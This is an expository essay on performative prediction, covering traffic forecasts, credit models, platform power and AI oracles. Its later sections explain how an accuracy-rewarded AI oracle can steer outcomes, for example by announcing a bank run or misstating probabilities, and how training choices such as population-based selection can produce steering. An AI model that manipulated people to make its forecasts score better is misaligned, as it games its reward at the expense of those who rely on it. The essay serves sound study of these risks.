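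In an earlier study of congestion, *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), groups of 15 agents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had average travel costs of 99 and 94, compared with 72 for people. Programs trained on the game by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good choices, averaged 66, so not all software that picks routes does worse than people. Another earlier study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), reports that language-model agents competing for limited capacity coordinate no better than people or simple baselines.

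The way an agent's history is presented to it can affect its behaviour as much as the choice of model. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equivalent routes for 40 rounds. When each agent received the full transcript of earlier rounds, the emptier route held about 15 per cent of the agents in an average round. When each received a summary instead, that share was about 40 per cent. Agents also changed routes less often when they saw only their own past choices.

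*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. All 40 agents took the same road on the first day, but after six days traffic had settled with 15 on one road and 25 on the other, and every trip took 65 minutes. The agents received no broadcast, and their designers had made them somewhat reluctant to change roads. In a similar test with departure times, agents without this reluctance overreacted and sometimes never settled.

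Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combine several models. Mixing models might not help much with this warning, because all the models they tested avoided the named road. If a third of the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, a third on Claude Haiku and a third on Gemini Flash, and each model responded as usual, only about 10 per cent of agents would take the emptier road. By the travel-time formula, the average trip would still take about 86 minutes.

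## Models retrained on data they have changed: performative prediction

A traffic service usually gives all drivers the same forecast, but a bank's credit model makes a separate prediction for each applicant. The bank later trains a new model on what those applicants did. If people change their behaviour in response to the model, the bank trains each new model on data that the previous one helped to produce.

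The study of such models is called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the field with *Performative Prediction* (2020). A later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner has the same main title.

### A lender and its applicants

The 2020 paper uses a simulated lender to illustrate the problem. The simulation starts from real records of 18,357 people, about 45 per cent of whom had defaulted on a loan. The lender predicts default with logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each of an applicant's features, such as age or monthly income, by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

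Applicants can change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they use, and how many open credit lines and property loans they have. They want a low score, but changing a feature carries a penalty that grows with the square of the change. They therefore do best by moving each of the three features by ε times its weight, in the direction that lowers the score, where ε (epsilon) is a setting of the simulation. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change.

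These changes make applicants look safer without making them more likely to repay. Everyone's score falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but the model now underestimates every applicant's risk. The lender retrains it on the new data and gets new weights. Applicants adjust to those, and the lender retrains again.

The applicants' reactions come from a formula, so the simulation shows what happens to a lender who keeps retraining if borrowers react that way, but it can't show how real borrowers would behave.

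### Stable and optimal models

Let θ (theta) stand for the model's parameters, which here are the weights. The distribution map D gives the data that each possible model would produce. For the lender, D(θ) consists of the applicants' adjusted features under model θ and a record of who defaults. A loss function measures how badly a model predicts a single case, and Risk(θ, Q) is the average loss of model θ on a set of data Q. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

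PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A performatively stable model θ_S is the best fit to its own data, so that for every other model θ

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

A performatively optimal model θ_O has the lowest performative risk, so that for every other model θ

Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ))

The lender can test a model for stability by comparing all models on the data from the model in use, whereas a test for optimality requires judging each rival on the data that the rival itself would produce.

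A small example, adapted from the biased coin example in the 2020 paper, shows how the two can differ. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers and a model with one parameter, θ. The model predicts a default risk of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe group. If the bank treated everyone alike, the true risks would be 0.7 and 0.3. But the bank charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default, so the actual risks are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise.

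| Model | θ | Predicted risk, risky group | Actual risk, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of interest | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Repeatedly retraining the model on the data it produces changes θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25, where the predictions are exactly right for both groups. Yet the optimal model has a lower average error, even though it overstates the risky group's default rate by nearly seven percentage points.

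To see why, let p be the predicted risk and q the actual risk. The expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The term q(1 − q) is the error that no prediction can remove, and it shrinks as q moves away from one half. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which makes risky borrowers default more often and safe borrowers less often. Both groups become easier to predict, and this reduces the expected error by more than the gap between p and q adds to it. Some borrowers in the risky group default who would have repaid under the stable model.

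A bank can confirm that its model is stable but can't easily tell whether it is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a stable model only has to beat the alternatives on data its owner already has. To confirm that a model is optimal, the bank would need to know how people would react to every other model. A stable model can therefore stay in use for years without any sign in the data that a better one exists.

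### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, which means that two models a distance d apart produce data at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points must travel to turn one set into the other. The setting ε in the lender simulation is also this sensitivity. The smoothness β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The curvature γ (gamma) is the least the slope can change when the model's parameters move by one unit.

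The proof tracks how one round of retraining changes the distance between two models. If the models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, and the slope of the average loss differs by at most βεd. The slope is zero at the best model for one set of data, so at that same model it is at most βεd on the other set. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the best model for the other set is at most βεd/γ away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of what it was.

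If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when people hardly react to the model. Suppose the loss is y × θ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the data respond with y = 0.01θ. For any nonzero y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so the best θ is −1 if y is positive and 1 if y is negative. Starting from θ = 0.5, y is 0.005 and retraining gives −1. Then y is −0.01 and retraining gives 1, after which the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The model θ = 0 would be stable, but retraining never reaches it.

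In the lender simulation, the curvature came mainly from a penalty on large weights. By the paper's figures, this penalty makes γ at least about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the proof covers only very small values of ε. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met the condition. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. In a version with only two features, both adjustable, retraining ended close to the optimal model for small ε and swung back and forth for large ε.

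The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The researchers also tried a slower method, in which the lender moves the weights only a small step after each round. None of the tested values of ε met the condition for this method's guarantee, but the weights still settled when ε was small.

Weak reactions also keep the stable and optimal models close together. The two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When the data barely respond to the model, a lender therefore loses little by using a stable model instead of the optimal one.

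### The bridge as a machine-learning problem

Kehrenberg and colleagues use car navigation as one of their three main examples. After a concert, an app predicts that a small country road will be faster than a partly blocked main road. The country road then jams because so many drivers take it.

The bridge forecast is an instance of this framework. The model is a single number, the published share x, and the loss is the squared difference between x and the share of drivers who take the bridge. The reaction function r is the distribution map. The average outcome minimizes the squared error, so retraining means publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. A stable model is therefore a consistent forecast.

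For this loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition for convergence is that ε, the steepest slope of the reaction function, upward or downward, is below 1. The same limit applies to rebroadcasting the last outcome.

The basic framework fits real traffic less well because it assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. A road that jammed ten minutes ago may still be jammed, whatever the sign shows now. Researchers have extended the framework to data that also depend on earlier models.

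A stable model can also be inaccurate if it is too simple. Suppose the bridge's reaction function is 0.9 − 0.5x on half of all mornings and 0.6 − 0.5x on the rest. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of morning can publish 0.6 on the first kind and 0.4 on the second, and be right every time. If the model has to publish the same figure every day, it settles on 0.5. The outcomes are then 0.65 and 0.35, which average 0.5, so retraining on a mixture of mornings leaves the forecast unchanged even though it is off by 0.15 every day.

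A performatively optimal forecast can still be bad for drivers. In the coast and valley example, the forecast with no error leaves drivers at the slow user equilibrium.

### When people react strongly

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumption of weak, smooth reactions "patently false in practice". Doctors, for example, often use a fixed threshold of predicted risk to decide on treatment.

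If reactions are strong but smooth, a developer can increase the curvature of the loss by penalising large predictions, a form of regularisation. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied this for a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose people would watch a video for one minute because of its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes. Without the penalty, retraining from a prediction of zero gives predictions of 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit.

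Now suppose the platform adds the square of the prediction to the loss. Each new prediction is then half the last watch time, and the predictions settle at 2 minutes. People watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, twice the prediction. But a video of twice the quality gets a prediction of 4 minutes, so the ranking still follows quality. Hardt proved that, with a large enough penalty, this works however strong the feedback is, as long as quality has some influence of its own. If promotion helps some videos more than others, though, the ranking no longer depends on quality alone.

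A traffic forecast has to give the right figure, not just the right ranking. When the bridge's reaction function is 1.5 − 1.5x, the same penalty stops the swings, but the service settles on a forecast of 43 per cent while 86 per cent of drivers take the bridge. Publishing the midpoint between the last forecast and the last outcome also stops the swings, and the forecast settles at the correct figure, 60 per cent.

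Hardt also describes a way to avoid waiting for the forecasts to settle. Suppose the service publishes 0.7 and the outcome is 0.45, then it publishes 0.45 and the outcome is 0.825. The forecast fell by 0.25 and the outcome rose by 0.375, so the slope is −1.5. If the reaction function is a straight line, it must be 1.5 − 1.5x, and after two mornings the service can calculate that a forecast of 0.6 will match its outcome.

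The search can be much harder when the model has many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. This puts it, along with finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), among the hardest of a class of problems that always have a solution but probably have no fast general method. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. But the closer εβ/γ is to 1, the more precise the answer must be for the problem to be hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method needs exponentially many rounds of retraining.

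A consistent forecast for the bridge is still easy to find because the model is a single number. If the reaction function is continuous, the service can publish 0.5, check whether the outcome is higher or lower, and halve the remaining range every morning. After ten mornings, it will know a consistent forecast to within a thousandth. This method does not work for a model with thousands of parameters that affect one another. But the hardness proof concerns the worst cases and does not show that credit scoring or navigation is one of them.

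A lender can avoid the difficulty by choosing between several models at random. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Suppose a lender has used 100 models from such a method, one after another, and now picks one of them at random each time. On average, this reproduces the data from those 100 rounds, and no single model would have done much better on that data than the 100 models did. The mixture is therefore approximately stable, however people react.

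Such a mixture can be stable and still be no help to policy makers. In the pandemic example, a forecaster can switch at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, so that many people fall ill half the time. The mixture is stable because a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest squared error of any fixed forecast on those data.

The lender also has to deploy all these models, which may be the main burden. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Their later method needs far fewer models to reach high precision, because making the result ten times more precise adds a roughly fixed number of models, whereas the older method multiplies the number. But the total also grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits a credit model with ten weights better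 than a neural network with millions.

### When the world changes too

Data can change because of a model or for unrelated reasons, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give hospital examples of both in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not a hospital uses a model. But if a model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted and staff prevent this with extra care, the model has changed the link between the patient's features and the outcome.

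Retraining can partly cope with both kinds of change. In Hardt's model, if the feedback is weak enough or the penalty large enough, the influence of the starting model fades even when conditions never settle. If conditions repeat, for example every week, the models also settle into a cycle. If conditions change without any pattern, there may be no single stable model.

Outside changes also make it harder to measure how people react. On the bridge with the weaker reaction, 0.9 − 0.5x, the service publishes 0.7 and gets 0.55, then publishes 0.55 and should get 0.625. But roadworks in the tunnel that morning push another tenth of the drivers onto the bridge, and the outcome is 0.725. From these figures, the service would calculate a slope of about −1.17 instead of −0.5 and wrongly conclude that drivers react strongly enough to make rebroadcasting fail.

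A developer who records every prediction can treat the prediction as one more input and estimate how the outcome depends on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this can work if the predictions contain some deliberate randomness. Without it, people with the same features may always get the same prediction, and the developer may not be able to tell from the data whether the features or the prediction affected the outcome. Publishing the Tokyo Bay forecast only on alternate days would serve the same purpose as the randomness.

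### Learning and steering

Perdomo's proof that a forecaster can learn to be right on average assumes that a forecast can affect the outcome but not the features used to make the forecast. For instance, a forecast of heart disease can change a patient's future health, but not the patient's age or smoking history. Perdomo also proved that if such forecasts are right on average across a wide enough range of checks, they are performatively stable.

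But they can have almost the highest performative risk possible. In Perdomo's one-point example, the forecaster who hovers around 0.5 has an average squared error of about 0.25, roughly the worst any fixed forecast could have. Always forecasting 0 would give an error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that accurate social prediction is always achievable but often undesirable because it ignores what a forecaster could gain by changing the outcome.

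Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this gain from ordinary improvement. If φ (phi) is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss on the current data, while steering lowers the part in brackets by moving people towards behaviour on which the model has a lower loss.

If the bank with two groups of borrowers replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the average error on the current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so nobody looking only at those data would recommend the change. Once borrowers react, the error falls to 0.1833. Steering the borrowers thus reduces the error by 0.0111, which more than offsets the 0.0069 added by fitting the current data less well.

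Steering can do great harm while improving a model's measured accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. A high prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. The readmission model has the opposite problem, because every readmission that staff prevent makes its warning look wrong.

### How far a platform can move people

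A small bank or a little-used app can't steer many people. *Performative Power*, a 2022 paper, proposes a measure of how much a company can. For each person u, let z(u) be what the person does now and z_f(u) what the person would do if the company took action f. The performative power P is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

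Here dist measures how different two behaviours are, and E is the expected value, an average over chance outcomes. For a navigation company, the actions could be changes to its route recommendations, with a distance of 1 if a driver takes a different road and 0 otherwise. P is then the largest share of drivers that the company could move to a different road. An experiment that tests one change gives only a lower bound on P, because another change might move more drivers.

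Researchers have measured such lower bounds for search engines. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, a 21 per cent increase on the second position's average of about 0.023.

In a later randomised experiment, researchers used a browser extension to rearrange search results. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the top result down the page changed its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. They also describe a rough calculation of how much of a website's total traffic Google could influence. If 80 per cent of the site's visitors come from Google, 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the average effect on them is 80 per cent of 66 per cent, Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.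 The 66 per cent comes from the experiment, but the 70 per cent is an assumption, so the result is only illustrative.

These estimates assume that one person's clicks don't affect another's, which is reasonable for search results over a short period. Drivers do affect one another, so measuring a navigation app's power would take a citywide change like the one in Google's ten-city experiment.

Competition can reduce this power. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two companies offering identical services have none, because users would leave either one as soon as it tried to steer them at their expense. Personalised predictions increase a company's power. A company with no performative power can only learn from the data as they are, while one with a great deal may profit more by changing what people do.

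## An AI oracle rewarded for accuracy

A company with performative power can decide to steer people. If developers reward an AI oracle for accuracy and its answers affect what happens, the oracle might steer people even though nobody decided that it should.

This now matters in practice because AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people. The website Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems, which it calls bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

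The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, similarly reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

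Tournament questions mostly concern events that a bot's entry hardly affects, such as an election in Nepal. The results therefore show skill at private predictions, as Docomo's test did for traffic on the Tokyo Bay crossing. But the same systems are becoming available to people who will act on the answers. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, while a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander expects businesses to ask such systems whether a new product line will make money, and thinks people should eventually be able to ask whether a marriage would last. The answers could affect whether the product line makes money and whether the marriage lasts.

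### What a reward for accuracy favours

Suppose the analyst in the bank-run example is an AI oracle. As before, the chance of a run is 0.2 if it announces a probability below 0.5, and 0.98 otherwise. Its developers score it by squared error, so a lower score is better.

If the oracle announces 0.2, its expected error is

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

If it announces 0.98, its expected error is

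0.98 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.02 × (0 − 0.98)² ≈ 0.02

Both answers are consistent and therefore honest, but announcing the run has about an eighth of the expected error of the other answer. An oracle that understands how depositors react and picks the answer with the lowest expected error will announce the run, and the bank will almost certainly fail.

The reward favours more certain outcomes, whether good or bad. If depositors were as easy to reassure as to frighten, so that a forecast of 0.02 also came true, the oracle would score equally well by saving the bank. In an essay on how oracles might behave outside their training, Hudson and Treutlein write that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI. An oracle would need far more influence to bring that about than one answer about one bank could give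 it.

Stuart Armstrong argues that a forecast that makes itself true can be arbitrarily bad for people. In his example, a perverse donor has written a £1 million cheque to a good cause and is willing to give as much as £2 million. The donor asks for a forecast of the gift, then changes the cheque to one pound less than the forecast. The only forecast that can come true is zero, which leaves the cause with nothing. A forecast of £2 million would be wrong by a pound but would nearly double the original gift.

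Armstrong points out that the future with a forecast will look much like the future without it only if the forecast changes behaviour very little. People tend to overlook this condition. If the forecast changes behaviour a lot, people may do things that nobody would otherwise have tried, and the forecast can be exactly right no matter how badly those things turn out.

Heitzig does not regard influence as a problem in itself, because people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced. The problem is that more than one answer may be consistent, so an oracle that selects among them chooses what happens. On this view, the bank oracle is dangerous because it can choose between 0.2 and 0.98 and its reward favors one of them.

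Some oracles may have little chance to make their forecasts come true. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) examines how likely a recognised market oracle's predictions are to be self-defeating. If such an oracle announced that a share price would rise by 10% next month, investors would buy immediately, and much of the rise would happen before the month began. But an oracle whose forecasts are self-defeating can still gain by using them to steer outcomes.

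### Why an honest answer may not score best

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives honest probability forecasts the best expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Once people react to the forecast, the oracle can also lower its error by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, examines how far an oracle's forecasts depart from honest ones as a result.

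Suppose the chance of a jam on the bridge is 0.9 − 0.5p when the oracle announces p. The consistent answer is 0.6. Substituting 0.9 − 0.5p for the true chance q in the formula for the expected squared error, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², gives

2p² − 2.3p + 0.9

which is lowest at p = 2.3/4 = 0.575. The true chance of a jam is then 0.6125.

| Announced chance | True chance | Error that honesty can't remove | Error from misstating the chance | Total |
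|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24000 | 0 | 0.24000 |
| 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.23734 | 0.00141 | 0.23875 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.22750 | 0.02250 | 0.25000 |

Slightly understating the risk attracts a few more drivers and makes a jam a little more likely. The outcome becomes easier to predict, which raises the oracle's expected reward by more than the misstatement lowers it. With an announcement of 0.5, the misstatement lowers the reward by more than the added predictability raises it. The oracle therefore departs from honesty even though only one forecast here is consistent.

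The same calculation works for any smooth reaction function. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives

p − q = s × (p − ½)

where s is the slope of the reaction function at p. Unless the best-scoring answer is 0 or 1, it has to satisfy this equation. It is therefore honest only if people don't react to small changes in the forecast, or if the answer happens to be exactly one half. The bank oracle could be honest because depositors in that example react only at the threshold. When forecasts are self-defeating, s is negative and the oracle understates whichever outcome is likelier. When they are self-fulfilling, it exaggerates. The credit model in the previous section overstated the default rate of its risky group for this reason.

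Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. Under such a rule, honesty is the only best answer when forecasts have no effect, but for some reaction functions with a single consistent forecast, that forecast does not score best. They also show that such cases are the norm. If a smooth reaction function is chosen at random, then under fairly mild conditions the probability is zero that the best-scoring forecast is both consistent and strictly between 0 and 1.

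How dishonest the oracle becomes depends on how strongly people react. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the announced and true chances differ by at most L/2, where L is the steepest slope of the reaction function. If L is below 1, the announced chance also differs from the consistent one by at most L/(2(1 − L)). When L is one half, these limits are 25 and 50 percentage points. The jam oracle's actual differences are much smaller, at 3.75 and 2.5 points.

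Self-fulfilling forecasts can come much closer to the limits. Suppose drivers fill their tanks when they hear that petrol may run out, so that the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5p. The consistent answer is again 0.6, with an expected error of 0.24. But the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. The oracle therefore does best by announcing that a shortage is certain, which raises the true chance to 0.8 and lowers the expected error to 0.2. This overstates the risk by 20 points and makes a shortage a third more likely than the consistent answer would.

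The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, gives the oracle less incentive to misstate the chance of a shortage. It scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty is unlimited if the oracle gave that outcome zero probability. The oracle would still announce a chance of about 0.82, and the true chance would then be about 0.71.

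Oesterheld and colleagues have their own bank-run example, in which depositors react smoothly and the consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their formula for the chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcing a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of a run gives the same expected squared error, 0.09, so an oracle restricted to honest answers would have no incentive to favour a run. Without that restriction, the reward in this example favours a run. The oracle's expected error is lowest, at 0.054, when it announces that a run is certain, which makes the true chance 94.6 per cent. Its best reassuring announcement, a chance of about 3 per cent, gives an error of 0.078.

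They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reaction functions and a version of squared error. The average gap between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. An oracle that put seven percentage points too much on one outcome and seven too little on another would have a gap of about that size. The gap was at least 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Forecasts strongly influenced outcomes in these simulations, so the results probably overstate the error to expect on ordinary questions.

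### Tuning the scoring rule

If designers know that people's reactions move the true probability by at most L points for each point of change in the announced one, they can tune the scoring rule to keep the oracle almost honest on yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, under which the penalty for a given misstatement grows rapidly with the true probability. This keeps the gap between the announced and true probabilities to at most L/K, where the designer chooses K. If L is one half, keeping the gap to at most one percentage point requires a K of 50.

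The drawback is that this rule rewards accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. With K at 50, a small misstatement lowers the expected reward about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one half. An AI system trained with this rule may become much worse at forecasting events with a probability near one half. A human expert would need rewards ranging from a few cents to millions of dollars. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has a similar defect.

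A tuned oracle also prefers some consistent answers to others. The exponential rule favours the highest consistent probability, which is 0.98 in the first bank-run example. Its mirror image, in which penalties grow as the probability falls, favours 0.2. A designer could use the mirror image to protect the bank, but would have to know in advance that a run is the worse outcome. Hudson and Treutlein object that steering an oracle towards the better answer brings back the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

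With three or more outcomes, even tuning the scoring rule fails. For any given limit on how strongly people react to a prediction, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When people react weakly, this level shrinks only in proportion to the strength of their reaction. The result applies even to a forecast of which of three roads will jam first.

### What training may produce

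An oracle that always gives the best-scoring answer would be performatively optimal. Whether training produces such an oracle depends on how the training works.

Suppose developers train the jam oracle on live forecasts. Each morning it announces the probability of a jam, and each evening they move that probability a tenth of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear road. If the oracle announces 0.6, jams raise the probability by 0.04 on 60 per cent of days and clear roads lower it by 0.06 on the other 40 per cent, so the average change is zero. If it announces 0.575, the true chance of a jam is 0.6125, and the announced probability rises by 0.00375 a day on average. The training therefore moves the oracle away from the best-scoring answer, 0.575, and towards the honest one, 0.6.

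This happens because each correction adjusts the forecast to better fit the day's outcome, as if a different forecast would have led to the same outcome. Treutlein and Hudson describe such training as having a stop-gradient. A gradient measures how the score changes as the forecast changes, and the stop-gradient blocks the part of that change that comes through people's reactions. They show that, with small enough steps, such training settles on a consistent forecast if it starts nearby and the slope of the reaction function at that forecast is below 1. The slope can be steeply negative, so this method reaches 0.6 even with the strong reaction, 1.5 − 1.5p, that makes rebroadcasting swing.

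Trial and error can give a different result. If developers have the oracle try many announcements, record the average score of each, and keep the best, the averages include each announcement's effect on drivers, so the oracle ends up at 0.575. Treutlein and Hudson note that several standard reinforcement learning methods work this way, including Q-learning, in which a system learns an estimated score for each possible action.

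With an incentive this weak, the steering would emerge very slowly. The two answers differ in expected error by only 0.00125, and the error varies far more than that from day to day. The developers would need nearly 40,000 days with each answer to tell reliably which has the lower expected error. In the first bank-run example the difference is 0.14, so about 15 tries of each answer would be enough. An oracle that could work out people's reactions in advance wouldn't need to try either answer.

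A stop-gradient does not prevent bad outcomes. If there are several consistent answers, which one the oracle settles on depends on where training began, and it could be the bank run. Treutlein and Hudson still think such an oracle is safer, because its answers are honest and it does not pick among consistent forecasts to serve a goal. They would prefer to ask oracles only about things the answers can't influence.

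Dividing the forecast among many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market that scores each trader for accuracy and publishes a weighted average of their forecasts. Each trader's influence is proportional to its weight, so if the slope is one half and the score is squared error, a trader with a fiftieth of the weight will give an answer within half a percentage point of the true chance. Alexander imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on each question. This would fit the model if the agents acted separately. If they were copies of one system, each might treat its own choice as evidence of what the others would do, and together they would have as much to gain as a single large trader.

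### Krueger's tests of hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed experimentally that a small change in training can turn a system that only forecasts outcomes into one that steers them. They call an incentive hidden when steering would improve a system's performance but the system does not steer. They worried that developers might rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing what keeps it hidden.

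Their simplest test uses a forecaster with no inputs and only two adjustable numbers, its forecasts of two random quantities. Both quantities average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the forecaster predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. If both normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one adds about 0.25 to its error and removes the other's entire error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

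Forecasters given ordinary training passed the test. This training corrects each forecast against the current round's outcome, so it ignores any benefit in the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several forecasters in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of forecasters from the best fifth. Many forecasters then failed the test, because the selection step compared their performance after a series of rounds, and those that had made their own task easier did better.

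The forecaster was made of two numbers, so it couldn't understand its influence on anything. It learned to steer because the selection process kept the learners that happened to steer. Treutlein and Hudson later cited this work as a way training could get round a stop-gradient. A company that keeps whichever version of its forecasting system has the best record on live questions runs a similar selection process, which could favour steering if the forecasts affect the outcomes.

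A second experiment tested whether training could keep a system focused on its immediate reward. The system played a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always earned a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raised the rewards available in the next. The designers set the learning method to count only the current reward, so a system that passed the test would always defect. Some systems trained by Q-learning or with the added selection step learned to cooperate with their future selves.

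Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They trained many learners in many copies of the same environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each round. If a learner made its copy more predictable, another learner got the benefit. This worked in both tests. It would be hard to arrange for public forecasts, since there is only one Tokyo Bay crossing and one banking system.

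The remedy also worked poorly in a simulated news service, where a system recommended articles and its users' interests changed in response. Population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did, so the choice of training method can increase drift even when the measure of success stays the same. Because the simulation had this drift built in, it can't show how much real recommendations change people.

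In later theoretical work, Oesterheld and colleagues calculated how large the incentive is for a forecaster that already takes its influence into account, and Treutlein and Hudson worked out which training methods ignore that influence. Neither tested a large language model that makes forecasts for real readers.

### Would an oracle learn to steer from old data?

Developers often train a forecasting system on past events. The system's answers could not have affected those events, so steering outcomes would never have improved its score, and the system may seem to have no way to learn to steer.

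Hudson and Treutlein accept the premise but not the conclusion. Because the training data never show a forecast influencing its outcome, training doesn't distinguish between an oracle that reports its probability estimates and one that gives whichever answer will score best. Both give the same answers to every question about the past, and they differ only when people begin to act on the answers, after training has ended. Suppose a forecast of 80 per cent would be accurate if published, and so would a forecast of 30 per cent. An oracle that maximises its expected score will give 80 per cent, while one that only reports its estimates could give either.

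They also give a reason to expect the harmless version. Both oracles have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate which announcement would score highest. This extra step never changes the answer on past data, so training that favours simpler methods should leave it out. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how a trained network represents its task, which we can't tell from the training scores. It is also weaker for systems that have learned to pursue rewards in other tasks before anyone uses them for forecasting.

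An oracle might also try to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. It could then give a poor answer today if that led people to ask many easy questions later. Or it might try to have its past forecasts turn out right. If it could later affect an event it had already forecast, it would have a reason to make that forecast come true. We can't use past data to tell these oracles from honest ones either.

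An oracle may search for forecasts that fulfil themselves even if it is prevented from recognising its own influence. Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle that accurately models the world, including the computer it runs on, but does not identify that computer as itself. To forecast the world correctly, it has to forecast what that computer will announce and how people will react. It may therefore search for an announcement that comes true, and arrive at a consistent forecast without aiming to influence people.

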